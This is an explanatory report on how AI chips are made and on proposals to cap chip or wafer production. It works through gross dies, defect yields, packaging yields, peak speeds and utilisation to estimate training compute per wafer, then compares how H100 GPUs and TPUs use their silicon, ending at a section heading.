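# Training compute per wafer: custom AI chips and general-purpose GPUs

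## Wafers, AI chips and the idea of capping production

An AI chip is an integrated circuit designed to train or run AI models. Factories make these chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon usually 300 mm across, and cut each wafer into rectangular pieces called dies. A large training run can occupy a data centre with thousands of these chips for months. Because only a handful of factories can make the most advanced chips, several research groups have proposed that an international agreement on AI should monitor chip production, and some would limit it.

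A government could set a production cap in wafers. The amount of AI training the cap allows would then depend on the design of the chips made from those wafers. NVIDIA and AMD sell general-purpose graphics processors (GPUs). Google and Amazon design custom chips for AI work, which might get more training out of the same silicon because they leave out circuits that training does not need. Whether they do depends on die areas, speeds and yields, and chip companies publish only some of these numbers.

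### From wafer to accelerator

NVIDIA's H100, announced in 2022, is a useful example of how an AI chip is made. Designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, an introduction from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). NVIDIA has no factory, so it sends the design files to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that fabricates most of the world's advanced chips. The layout goes onto a set of photomasks, which work like stencils. In TSMC's fabrication plant, or fab, machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light through a mask, and etch the material underneath wherever the developed coating has gaps. Hundreds of such steps build up the transistors and then the metal wiring that connects them.

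Most of these steps treat the whole wafer at once, but the lithography machine exposes it to light one small rectangle at a time, projecting the mask onto each. That rectangle measures at most 26 by 33 mm in current machines, so a single die ordinarily cannot exceed 858 mm². The H100's die, at 814 mm², is close to this limit. A speck of dust or a flaw in the process spoils more silicon on a large die than on a small one. The share of dies that a maker can sell is called the yield.

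How much circuitry fits on a die depends on the process node, a generation of manufacturing technology. Newer nodes fit more transistors into each square millimetre. Nodes have names such as 5 nm and 3 nm, which once described the size of a feature on the chip but are now only labels. TSMC makes the H100 on a variant of its 5 nm family. Designers cannot simply move a finished layout to another node, because they design it with a kit of data that the fab supplies for one process.

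After fabrication, the dies are cut and tested, and the good ones go on to advanced packaging. TSMC's main method is CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), which places the H100's die on a thin layer of silicon, the interposer, next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Each stack contains several memory dies, with electrical connections running vertically through the silicon. The memory sits this close because the compute die would otherwise spend much of its time waiting for data. An H100 package has six HBM stacks, of which the common versions use five. The finished package is one accelerator, ready to be installed in a server.

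An accelerator can also contain more than one compute die. NVIDIA's Blackwell, the generation after the H100, joins two dies that are each near the largest size lithography can print, and buyers still think of the pair as one GPU.

Chip companies therefore compete for several scarce inputs at once. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware, counts three of them separately in its *AI chip components documentation*: advanced logic wafers on TSMC's 3 to 5 nm nodes, CoWoS packaging capacity, and HBM. It does so because two accelerators can use them in very different proportions. Interposers and memory dies are also made from wafers, so any rule about wafers would have to specify which ones it counts. The natural choice is the logic wafers that become compute dies.

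### FLOP and matrix multiplication

A chip's work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in a format that allows fractions. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two uses of the abbreviation. The number of FLOP in a training run measures the total work done and is a rough proxy for what the resulting model can do. FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips.

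Nearly all the FLOP in training come from multiplying matrices. Each layer of a neural network holds a large grid of adjustable numbers, called weights. To process a word, the computer multiplies the numbers that represent it by the weights and adds up the products. It handles many words at once, so it multiplies one matrix by another. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows takes about 2n³ operations. The steps between multiplications, such as replacing negative values with zero, need only a few operations for each of n² entries. If n is 10,000, the multiplication takes about 2 trillion operations, while replacing the negative values takes about 100 million.

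Training also works backwards through the network to find how each weight should change, which adds two more matrix multiplications per layer. In total, training takes about six FLOP per weight for each token (a word or part of a word). The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by this rule its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) put it at 3 × 10²⁴ in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

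They also calculate how long training would take on a small cluster. An H100 has a peak speed of 990 TFLOP per second (990 trillion FLOP per second) with 16-bit numbers, and about twice that with 8-bit numbers. Sixteen H100s, using 8-bit numbers and sustaining half their peak speed, would need 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. These times depend a good deal on the number format and on the sustained speed, which is below the peak because no real training run keeps every chip fully busy.

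### Four families of AI chips

Epoch AI treats NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon as the leading designers of AI accelerators. NVIDIA is by far the largest. IAPS estimated that it had 80 to 95 percent of the market, excluding Google's chips, and that it shipped 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. GPUs were first built to draw graphics, which requires many similar calculations in parallel, and programmers later found that the same hardware suited scientific computing and neural networks. AMD's competing data-centre line, Instinct, also powers some of the largest scientific supercomputers. AMD assembles recent Instinct models from many smaller dies.

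Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), a chip designed for one kind of work. Google built the first version to run neural networks in its own data centres and made later versions suitable for training. Trainium is the equivalent from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing company, which uses it in its own data centres and rents it to customers.

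Custom AI chips and general-purpose GPUs are more alike than their names suggest. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs contain dedicated matrix units, as TPUs do. According to IAPS, the difference is that the GPUs also have features for work unrelated to deep learning, such as genomics and graph analysis. The presence of these features doesn't show how much of the die they occupy, and a custom chip also needs space for memory, wiring and control circuits. Calling a chip "custom" is therefore weak evidence that it uses its silicon better.

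### Why proposals look at chip production

The idea of slowing AI by regulating chip factories (fabs) predates the current AI boom. The essay *Slowing Moore's Law* argued that global regulation of fabs could delay the emulation of human brains on computers, because brain emulation would require huge numbers of cheap processors, and the fabs that make them are expensive and vulnerable to state power. Recent proposals rely on much the same facts but concern large AI models instead of brain emulations.

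The AI chip supply chain depends on very few companies and plants. Scher and colleagues estimate that TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic dies in AI chips. Most AI chips in 2025 were made on versions of its 5 nm node, which probably only two or three plants could produce. Advanced fabs depend on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines made by a single company, ASML of the Netherlands, and two or three companies dominate HBM. Even the broader count in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) comes to fewer than 20 fabs. Packaging is more concentrated still. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), no other company matches TSMC's CoWoS in scale or yield, and a covert fab for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because of its size and complexity. The main exception is China, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge has an emerging supply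 chain of its own.

Inspectors could monitor data centres instead, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* accepts that this may be enough inside one country. It is less convincing between rival states, because one could build a secret data centre or spread a training run over several sites. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips would be easy to find and one with 10,000 probably would be too, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. Inspectors would not have to search for chips they had tracked since fabrication.

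*The Closing Window* (2026) describes the industry's present concentration as an asset for governance and recommends that governments preserve it through export controls on chipmaking equipment. In a loose sense, the factories already limit AI. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) found that company leaders planning to expand consistently named manufacturing capacity for AI chips as the bottleneck. It also quoted an executive at Broadcom, which works on Google's chips, as saying that TSMC was reaching its limits.

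A limit on production would not cover the millions of accelerators that already exist. The MIRI draft would have governments locate them and bring every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a monitored facility.

### What the proposals would monitor or limit

Article VI of the MIRI draft would require monitoring of chip production from the fabrication of HBM and logic dies through testing, packaging, assembly and sale, until the chips were in a declared facility. A plant that inspectors could not track would have to stop making AI chips until they could. The seventh paragraph would let the agreement's Executive Council, at first the United States and China, limit the total number of AI chips that the world makes each year. The limit is meant to prevent a country from stockpiling chips, withdrawing from the agreement and building a superintelligence before anyone could react. It would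 leave room for replacing old chips and for modest growth. The paragraph gives no figure and does not specify whether a chip with two large dies counts the same as a chip with one small die.

Under Article VIII of the draft, the coalition would also either supervise or ban research into designing faster or more efficient AI chips and into better ways of fabricating them. Without such a clause, designers could still get more compute from each wafer under a limit on production.

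The website If Anyone Builds It, a companion to the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, carries a closely related treaty draft. The notes to its chip production article recommend starting with HBM, logic dies and the later steps of packaging, testing and server assembly, along with key inputs such as lithography machines. Treaty parties could sell chips to each other but not to outsiders. If monitoring and smuggling prevention proved infeasible, the fallback would be a ban on all new AI chips, which would also prevent their harmless uses. These notes match those in the MIRI draft almost word for word, so the two texts are better read as one proposal than as independent support for the same idea.

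Al Ramiah and colleagues give the fullest account of a quota. Governments would define a high-performance AI chip by its compute density, its memory bandwidth or its score on a standard benchmark, and would then allocate national quotas under an international agreement. Chipmakers would need a licence to produce above set thresholds. They model the proposal on the American system for controlled medicines, in which the Drug Enforcement Administration sets annual production quotas according to expected legitimate use. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes a cap more briefly, with inspectors visiting fabs to check that they make no more than a set number of chips.

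Other plans call for inspection but no cap on production. Plan A, which the AI Futures Project released in 2026, would register and inspect chip factories, their customers and the data centres that house the chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends it with the same comparison to controlled medicines and guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few percent. That guess covers the cost of paperwork and security. A production cap that left buyers short of chips could raise prices far more.

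### A limit in wafers

A wafer cap would limit the number of wafers that may be made into AI accelerators in a given period. No published proposal appears to include one, though two come close. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that chipmakers record every batch of wafers in a tamper-proof ledger, but only so that inspectors can check a quota on chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists silicon wafers among the materials that governments might control, but does not suggest a number.

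A cap on wafer production is reasonable to consider because the alternatives have faults. A limit on the number of chips would favour companies that put more silicon into each chip, as Blackwell does with its two dies. A limit on total compute would target the right quantity, but it would need an agreed way to rate every new design. The MIRI draft uses a rating from American export rules, which is a chip's peak speed in TFLOP per second times the number of bits in each number it multiplies. The H100 scores 15,840 with both 16-bit and 8-bit numbers. People are likely to dispute such ratings whenever a new number format appears. Wafers, by contrast, are physical objects that fabs already count. Inspectors would still have to separate AI wafers from others, since the same processes also make smartphone chips, but AI chips are easy to recognise by their matrix units and large HBM capacity.

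A wafer cap has a weakness: it limits silicon without fixing how much compute that silicon provides. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies receive 1,000 wafers each. The first gets 60 working accelerators from each wafer, each with a peak speed of 1,000 TFLOP per second. The second makes larger accelerators and gets only 30 per wafer, but each has a peak speed of 2,500 TFLOP per second. The first company then has a total peak speed of 60 million TFLOP per second and the second has 75 million, a quarter more from the same number of wafers. But if the first company's chips sustain 45 percent of their peak speed in real training runs and the second's sustain only 30 percent, the first has 27 million TFLOP per second of useful speed and the second has 22.5 million. The first company can therefore train the larger model, despite its lower total peak speed.

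## Calculating training compute per wafer

The training compute that a wafer supplies depends on how many working accelerators it yields, how fast they are, and how fully and for how long training keeps them busy. One multiplication combines these quantities:

Training compute per wafer = gross dies × die yield × packaging yield ÷ compute dies per accelerator × peak compute per accelerator × utilisation × operating time

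Gross dies are the complete dies that fit on a wafer, whether or not they work. Die yield is the share of them that the maker can sell, and packaging yield is the share of accelerators that still work after packaging. Dividing by the number of compute dies per accelerator converts dies into accelerators, since an H100 needs one compute die and a Blackwell GPU needs two. Utilisation is the share of peak compute that a training run sustains. An accelerator that combines dies from several process nodes, as some of AMD's do, needs a separate wafer count for each node.

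### Gross dies

A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², or nearly 87 times the area of an H100 die. Far fewer than 87 dies fit, because the wafer is round and the dies are rectangular, so some positions at the rim hang over the edge. A common estimate subtracts them:

N = πD²/(4A) − πD/√(2A)

D is the usable diameter of the wafer and A is the area of a die. The first term, πD²/(4A), is the wafer's area divided by the die's area. The edge correction, πD/√(2A), is the wafer's circumference divided by the diagonal of a square die. It amounts to guessing that one die is lost for each diagonal's length of the wafer's edge. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* (Du, Huang and Zardini, 2026) uses this version of the formula in a model that covers a chip's development from the choice of neural network to manufacturing.

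Fabs also get no good dies from the outermost ring of the wafer. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* assumes a loss of 3 mm at the edge, which leaves a usable diameter of 294 mm. For the H100's 814 mm² die, the formula gives 83.4 − 22.9 = 60.5, or 60 complete dies. For a 100 mm² die, it gives 613. The smaller dies cover 90 percent of the usable area, compared with 72 percent for the H100 dies, so a large die wastes more of the wafer even before accounting for defects.

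The estimate is rough for dies this large. Its accuracy varies with the die's area and the ratio of its sides, and *Investigation of gross die per wafer formulas* (de Vries, 2005) gives adjusted coefficients for several such formulas, based on comparisons with exact counts. The formula probably gives too low a count for the H100. A regular grid fits 68 square 814 mm² dies inside a 294 mm circle. *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025), a post by Cerebras, which makes chips nearly as wide as a wafer, counts 72 H100-sized dies on a full 300 mm wafer.

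Some of those positions may not hold a product. According to the trade magazine Semiconductor Digest, fabs fit test circuits into the lanes left between dies for the saw where they can, but often have to give up some die positions as well. Each lost position reduces output by 1.7 percent on a wafer with 60 dies, and by 0.2 percent on one with 613. The 60 used below is therefore a cautious figure and may be a tenth or more too low.

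### Defects and die yield

In the simplest yield model, defects, such as particles that short two wires, land at random, and a single one ruins a die. If the wafer has d defects per unit area, the chance that a die of area A has none is e^(−Ad). Leachman (2014), in *Yield Modeling and Analysis*, a set of lecture notes on chip manufacturing, calls this the Poisson model and considers it accurate for small dies.

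Cerebras cites a reported density of about 0.001 defects per mm² for TSMC's 5 nm process. At that density, an H100 die would have 0.81 defects on average, and 44 percent of H100 dies would have none, compared with 90 percent of 100 mm² dies.

The Poisson model is too pessimistic about large dies because real defects cluster. Several often hit the same die, which leaves more of the others clean. The usual correction is the negative binomial model:

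Die yield = (1 + Ad/α)^(−α)

Here a lower α means that defects cluster more. Leachman notes that the result is almost the same as the Poisson model's once α reaches about 10. Du and colleagues use values between 1 and 8, though for nodes much older than those in AI chips. If α is 3, the yield is 49 percent for the H100 die and 91 percent for the 100 mm² die.

At 0.001 defects per mm², the usable part of a wafer has about 68 defects, regardless of die size. These can ruin at most 68 of the 613 dies on the small-die wafer, or 11 percent, but they ruin about half of the 60 dies on the H100 wafer. Splitting a large design into smaller dies can reduce this loss, and IAPS lists higher yield among the reasons for combining several small dies in one package.

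Defect density is uncertain and changes over time. *CATCH* (2025), a cost model for chips made of several dies, assumes 0.005 defects per mm² for TSMC's 3 nm generation in most of its calculations, five times the figure Cerebras cites for 5 nm. At the higher density, only 8 percent of dies as large as the H100's would be free of defects. That density is a modeling assumption, not a fab measurement. *CATCH* also notes that new processes have more defects than mature ones. A wafer from a node's first months can therefore supply much less compute than one made two years later, though a wafer cap would count them equally.

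Random defects cause only part of the loss. Films are often uneven near a wafer's rim, for example, so dies there fail more often than the formula predicts. In 2002 and 2003, Leachman and a colleague surveyed fabs at five chipmakers and found that such systematic losses were about as large as those from random defects. The survey covered nodes from 350 to 180 nm, so the proportion may be different today.

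Leachman also separates die yield from line yield, which measures the loss of whole wafers when someone breaks one or a machine skips a step. A cap on wafers entering production would therefore allow slightly less compute than an equal cap on finished wafers. Epoch AI counts finished wafers.

### Rescuing dies with faulty cores

An H100 die does not usually have to be perfect to be sold. According to NVIDIA's white paper, the die has 144 identical cores, which the company calls streaming multiprocessors, and each core contains four matrix units. The main version of the H100 has 132 cores enabled, and a slower version on a standard expansion card (PCIe) has 114. Both use only 50 of the die's 60 MB of shared cache and 10 of its 12 memory controllers. Because the cores are interchangeable, NVIDIA can switch off a faulty one and still sell the die. The white paper groups the cores in pairs, and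 the main version has 66 of the 72 pairs enabled, so a die can have faults in six pairs and still be sold as a full-price H100.

The number of dies this saves depends on how much of the area consists of replaceable parts. Cerebras says that caches, memory controllers and internal wiring may take up as much as half of such a die, although designers can give these parts spares too. With the negative binomial model and 0.001 defects per mm², the H100's yield would be 68 percent if half of its area could not tolerate a defect, and 82 percent if only a quarter could not. A yield of 80 percent is therefore plausible, but it assumes that only about a quarter of the die is this vulnerable, which NVIDIA has not confirmed.

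To salvage defective dies, NVIDIA gives up 12 of the 144 cores, or 8 percent, even on a flawless die. The wafer still supplies more working cores this way. If NVIDIA sold only perfect dies with all 144 cores running, it could sell about 49 percent of its dies. With 132 cores per die and a yield of 80 percent, the wafer supplies about one and a half times as many working cores.

Some dies that fail the test for the main version may still qualify for the PCIe version, which has 76 percent of the main version's peak speed. The formula can account for them by using the average speed of all dies sold. If they made up a tenth of the dies sold, the wafer's total would fall by about 2 percent. More detailed models work core by core. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) applies the negative binomial model to each core and simulates many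 chips to find how many working cores remain connected.

Cerebras takes the same idea much further. Its third-generation chip is a single square of 46,225 mm² with 970,000 cores, of which 900,000 are active. Each core takes up about 0.05 mm², so a defect wastes very little silicon, whereas Cerebras estimates the loss in an H100 at about 6 mm². The company has an interest in this comparison, and it concedes that an H100 core is probably smaller than 6 mm². Its chip still shows that a large die need not have a low yield if the parts that can fail separately are small enough.

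Defective TPUs are harder than defective GPUs to rescue by switching off whole units. A GPU spreads its work over many small cores, while a TPU has a few very large matrix units, as StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish* explains. In TPUs up to the fifth generation, according to SemiAnalysis' *Matrix Multiply Unit*, each unit is a grid of 128 by 128 cells that can perform 16,384 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle. Later TPUs have larger grids. An H100 core performs 2,048 such steps per cycle with 16-bit numbers, so switching off one of the older TPU grids removes as much compute as switching off eight H100 cores. On a hypothetical chip with eight grids, a single spare would take up an eighth of the matrix compute, whereas NVIDIA's twelve spare cores together take up a twelfth.

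A TPU designer could instead make the grid itself repairable. Numbers pass from cell to cell, so one broken cell corrupts the sums that travel through it, but extra wiring can bypass its row or column. The grid then works as a slightly smaller one. Losing one column of 128 reduces the unit's speed by less than 1 percent, and the bypass circuits take up some area. Google does not appear to have published how it salvages faulty TPU dies or what share of them it can use. Assuming that a TPU has the same yield as a GPU of equal area is therefore a guess, and it may favour the TPU.

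### Packaging and Epoch AI's wafer estimates

A good die can still be lost in packaging. The maker tests each finished package, including with a "burn-in" at extreme temperatures and voltages. If the package fails, the compute die and the memory attached to it go to waste.

Epoch AI includes this loss in a calculation that runs the other way, from accelerators to wafers:

Logic wafers = accelerators ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

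The figure for dies per wafer already accounts for accelerators with more than one compute die. Epoch AI puts die yields at advanced nodes at 50 to 85 percent, with lower yields for larger dies. The negative binomial model gives a yield of about 50 percent for the H100 if NVIDIA could sell only perfect dies, and a yield of 85 percent would require NVIDIA to salvage most of the faulty ones.

Epoch AI models packaging yields of 95 to 99 percent for CoWoS-S, the established version of TSMC's process, which is used for the H100, TPUs, Trainium and AMD's chips. Blackwell needs a newer version, CoWoS-L, which had lower yields at first. A mask change had fixed the problem by late 2024, but Epoch AI still models CoWoS-L yields as somewhat lower than those of CoWoS-S.

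Neither TSMC nor the chip designers disclose these yields. Epoch AI estimates them from public specifications, analysts' reports and press coverage, then draws 10,000 random combinations of values from its ranges to produce 90 percent intervals. Its checks against outside figures are encouraging but do little to confirm the die yields. In one, it divided NVIDIA's $1.9 billion write-down on the H20, a GPU that came under American export restrictions in April 2025, by its estimate of the cost of making one. This gave 600,000 to 700,000 chips, in line with independent reports. But HBM dominates the cost of an accelerator, and logic wafers made up only about 13 percent of the four designers' component spending in 2025, so an error of a fifth in die yield would change the cost estimate by only about 3 percent.

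### Choosing the peak speed

Chip companies publish several peak speeds for the same chip, and choosing the wrong one can cause a larger error than any of the yields does. NVIDIA's product page lists the H100 at 1,979 TFLOP per second in BF16, a 16-bit format, and 3,958 in FP8, an 8-bit format. Both speeds are with sparsity, and the chip is half as fast without it, according to a footnote in NVIDIA's datasheet.

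Sparsity here means that two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, which lets the matrix units skip half of the multiplications. Large training runs usually use dense matrices, which do not have this pattern, so the relevant speeds for training are about 989 TFLOP per second in BF16 and 1,979 in FP8. These figures are easy to confuse because 1,979 is also the sparse speed in BF16. NVIDIA's earlier white paper lists dense speeds of 1,000 and 2,000 but labels them preliminary.

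The number format matters as much as sparsity. A training run takes the same number of FLOP in 8-bit and 16-bit formats, but at the H100's FP8 speed it could finish in half the time. The right speed to use depends on how companies train their models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of accelerator shipments, rates every chip by its dense 8-bit speed because Epoch AI understands that major AI labs now widely use 8-bit formats for both training and inference. This is a general judgement rather than a count of training runs, and it doesn't cover 4-bit formats such as FP4. Peak speed usually doubles again in FP4, but a training estimate should use that speed only if there is evidence that the run would use FP4 for most of its multiplications.

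Even a run in FP8 seldom gets the full doubling in speed. The H100's Transformer Engine, which manages 8-bit training, switches between FP8 and a 16-bit format to preserve accuracy. If 80 percent of the operations ran in FP8 and the rest in 16 bits, the run would be at most 1.67 times as fast as one entirely in 16 bits.

A comparison between two chips is misleading if their speeds are for different number formats, or if only one speed assumes sparsity. Epoch AI calculates that Google's TPU v7 can perform about 2.3 times as many dense 8-bit operations per second as an H100, or roughly 4,550 TFLOP per second. Comparing that speed with the H100's dense BF16 speed would give a ratio of 4.6, twice the correct one, while comparing it with the H100's sparse FP8 speed would give only 1.15. Converting any of these ratios to compute per wafer also requires accounting for the different amounts of silicon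 the two accelerators use.

When both chips are measured in the same format, the choice between BF16 and FP8 matters less. Epoch AI notes that the ratio between two chips is usually similar in either format, because most chips double their speed when the number of bits halves. BF16 is more convenient for comparisons that include older chips without FP8 circuits, and FP8 is closer to what the leading labs seem to use now.

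### One wafer of H100s

The H100 is a good test of the formula because NVIDIA publishes its die area and peak speed. The yields and the utilisation have to be assumptions. Suppose that 80 percent of the 60 gross dies are good enough to sell and 97 percent of the packages work:

60 × 0.80 × 0.97 ÷ 1 = 46.6 accelerators

Each H100 has a peak speed of 989 TFLOP per second in dense BF16, so the H100s from one wafer have a combined peak of about 46,000 TFLOP per second. If a training run sustains 40 percent of that, which is within the range reported for real runs, the useful speed is about 18,400 TFLOP per second. A year has 31.5 million seconds, so one wafer supplies about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP of training a year. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which the H100s from about six wafers could supply in a year.

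Every input except the number of dies per accelerator multiplies the result, so a 10 percent error in any of them changes the answer by about 10 percent. The error could be larger for some inputs than for others. The table varies one input at a time and keeps the others at their example values. The yield ranges come from Epoch AI, the highest die count comes from Cerebras, and the ranges for utilisation and operating time are illustrative.

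| Input | Value in the example | Range | Training compute per wafer in a year (10²³ FLOP) | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross dies | 60 | 60 to 72 | 5.8 to 7.0 | 1.2 |
| Die yield | 80% | 50% to 85% | 3.6 to 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Packaging yield | 97% | 95% to 99% | 5.7 to 5.9 | 1.04 |
| Peak speed | 989 TFLOP/s (BF16) | BF16 to FP8 | 5.8 to 11.6 | 2.0 |
| Utilisation | 40% | 30% to 50% | 4.4 to 7.3 | 1.7 |
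| Time spent training | whole year | half to whole year | 2.9 to 5.8 | 2.0 |

Among the chip's properties, number format has the largest effect, followed by die yield and utilisation, while packaging yield has little effect. FP8 at most doubles the result, because some operations stay at 16 bits and a run may sustain a smaller share of the higher peak. With BF16 and a full year of training, the result would range from 2.7 to 9.4 × 10²³ FLOP if all the other chip and yield inputs took their lowest or highest values together.

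Operating time depends more on the owner than on the chip's design. A company that used its accelerators to serve customers half of the time would get half as much training from them. Accelerators last several years, though Epoch AI notes that people disagree about how many. Over four years of constant training, the wafer in the example would supply 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under a yearly wafer cap, the total compute in use would therefore keep growing until companies retired old chips as fast as they added new ones.

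Die area is not in the table because it affects both the number of gross dies and the die yield. Suppose NVIDIA could make the H100's die 10 percent smaller without reducing its speed. The formula would give 68 gross dies instead of 60, and the yield would rise from 80 to about 82 percent because each die would have fewer defects on average. Together these would raise compute per wafer by about 16 percent. An error in an estimated die area is magnified in the same way, which is a problem for custom chips whose makers do not disclose die sizes.

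Comparing two chips can be easier than estimating either one alone. If TSMC makes both on the same node and their dies are similar in size, an error in the assumed defect density shifts both estimates in the same direction and mostly cancels out of their ratio, but an error in one chip's die area, spare circuits or utilisation affects the ratio in full.

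## How GPUs and custom chips use their silicon

A chip can do more matrix multiplication per square millimetre if its designers give more of the die to multipliers or make each multiplier smaller. If the chip will only run neural networks, they can make room for more multipliers by leaving out circuits for other work and replacing flexible control circuits with a fixed pattern of data movement. They can also shrink each multiplier by using numbers with fewer bits. Success would show up as a higher compute density, which is peak compute divided by die area.

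Supplying a chip's multipliers with numbers is harder than multiplying them. According to SemiAnalysis, a DRAM cell takes tens of nanoseconds to respond, while a transistor switches in less than one. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) reports that fetching 64 bits from off-chip DRAM takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for one arithmetic operation. GPUs and custom chips therefore both try to use each number many times after fetching it, but in different ways.

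### Multiplication in a systolic array

Google began using its first TPU in 2015. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the chip's matrix unit as a grid of 256 by 256 cells, each of which can multiply two 8-bit numbers and add the product to a running sum. This kind of grid is called a systolic array, after the heartbeat, because data moves through it in regular pulses.

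A grid of two by two cells is enough to show how it works. Suppose the chip has to multiply the input row (1, 2) by a matrix of weights with the rows (3, 4) and (5, 6). It first loads one weight into each cell, so the top cells hold 3 and 4 and the bottom cells hold 5 and 6. The multiplication then takes three clock cycles:

1. The input 1 enters the top-left cell, which multiplies it by 3. The cell passes the product, 3, down and the input, 1, to the right.
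2. The input 2 enters the bottom-left cell, which multiplies it by 5 and adds the 3 from above. The sum, 13, is the first number of the answer. Meanwhile, the top-right cell multiplies 1 by 4 and passes 4 down.
3. The bottom-right cell multiplies 2 by 6 and adds the 4 from above. The sum, 16, is the second number of the answer.

Another input row can follow one cycle behind the first, so all the cells are soon busy in every cycle.

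In the first TPU, the weights come from off-chip DRAM through a queue. The grid takes 256 cycles to load a full set, but it can load the next set while using the current one. A 24 MiB on-chip memory called the Unified Buffer holds the inputs, and another 4 MiB below the grid collects the finished sums. In each cycle the chip reads 256 inputs and performs 65,536 multiply-add steps, so it uses each input 256 times per read.

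The cells need very little control logic because they take their numbers from neighbouring cells and never look up an address. A single 12-byte instruction can start the multiplication of many input rows. One of Google's networks processed 200 rows at a time, so one instruction covered 13 million multiply-add steps.

A larger grid would use each input more often but fit fewer matrices well. In an example from Jouppi and colleagues, the 256-wide grid covers a 600 by 600 matrix in nine steps, which take 18 microseconds in total. A 512-wide grid would need only four steps, but much of it would hold no useful weights, and each step would take four times as long, for a total of 32 microseconds.

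### Multiplication in a GPU

Google compared its TPU with NVIDIA's K80, a GPU that has no dedicated matrix units. A GPU core runs threads, or small streams of work, in groups of 32 that carry out the same instruction on different numbers. For each multiply-add, a thread on the K80 reads two inputs and a running total from its registers, the small memories closest to the arithmetic circuits, and writes the new total back. One instruction therefore performs only 32 multiply-adds before the core has to schedule another. This design is flexible enough to suit many kinds of program, but it needs a lot of register space and control logic for each multiplier.

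NVIDIA added tensor cores to its data-centre GPUs with the V100 in 2017. A tensor core multiplies small blocks of numbers instead of single pairs. On the H100, a large multiplication runs roughly as follows:

1. A copying unit moves a block of each matrix from HBM, through the shared cache, into a fast memory inside one of the GPU's 132 cores.
2. A group of 128 threads issues one instruction, which can multiply a block of 64 by 16 numbers by a block of 16 by 256.
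3. The core's four tensor cores perform the 262,144 multiply-add steps in about 128 cycles and add the results to running totals in the registers.
4. The threads repeat this with the next pair of blocks until the totals are complete, and then write them to memory.

The table compares the three chips. For the TPU it assumes 200 input rows, and for the H100 it assumes the largest 16-bit instruction.

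| | K80 | H100 | First TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where inputs wait | Registers | Fast memory in each core | Unified Buffer |
| Where running totals are kept | Registers | Registers | Accumulators below the grid |
| Multiply-add steps per instruction | 32 | 262,144 | 13 million |
| Multiply-add steps per input value | 0.5 | 51 | 112 |

Tensor cores bring the H100 within about a factor of two of the first TPU in how many times it uses each number, while the K80 was behind by a factor of more than 200. Blackwell goes further by keeping the running totals in a separate memory for the tensor cores, much as the TPU does.

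Besides its tensor cores, the H100 still has the other parts of a GPU. Its registers alone hold about 33 MB, more than all the on-chip memory of the first TPU. Threads need these registers for work other than matrix multiplication, and software has to coordinate copying data, multiplying matrices and the steps in between. A TPU compiler plans most of this coordination in advance.

### The first TPU's area and its lead over the K80

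The floor plan that Jouppi and colleagues published shows that data buffers took up 37 percent of the first TPU's die, compute 30 percent, input and output 10 percent, and control 2 percent. Even with so little control logic, the grid of multipliers accounted for only about a quarter of the die.

The TPU and the K80 were both made on 28 nm processes, so manufacturing differences affect this comparison less than most. The TPU had 65,536 multipliers and each of the K80's two dies had 2,496, a ratio the paper rounds to 25. Google did not disclose the TPU's exact die area but said it was at most half that of a 662 mm² Intel processor, or 331 mm². A K80 die measured 561 mm². The TPU's peak speed was 92 trillion operations per second and a K80 die's was 2.8 trillion, so the TPU had at least 55 times as much peak compute per mm².

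Most of this lead came from the number format. The TPU multiplied 8-bit integers, while the K80 multiplied 32-bit floating-point numbers. Jouppi and colleagues cite an estimate that an 8-bit integer multiplier can take up a sixth of the area of a 16-bit floating-point multiplier, and that an 8-bit integer adder can be 38 times smaller than its 16-bit floating-point equivalent. When both inputs had 16 bits, the TPU ran at a quarter of its full speed, which would reduce its lead in density to about 14 times. That figure still compares 16-bit integers with 32-bit floating-point numbers. *Learning on Hardware* (Baischer, Wess and TaheriNejad, 2021) also names narrower arithmetic as the main reason custom chips had reached higher densities than GPUs.

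The first TPU also could not be used for training, which at the time nearly always required floating-point numbers, so Google bought GPUs for that work. Later TPUs could train models, but their floating-point multipliers needed more chip area than 8-bit integer ones. The first TPU's lead over the K80 is therefore weak evidence about training compute per wafer.

### How GPUs narrowed the gap

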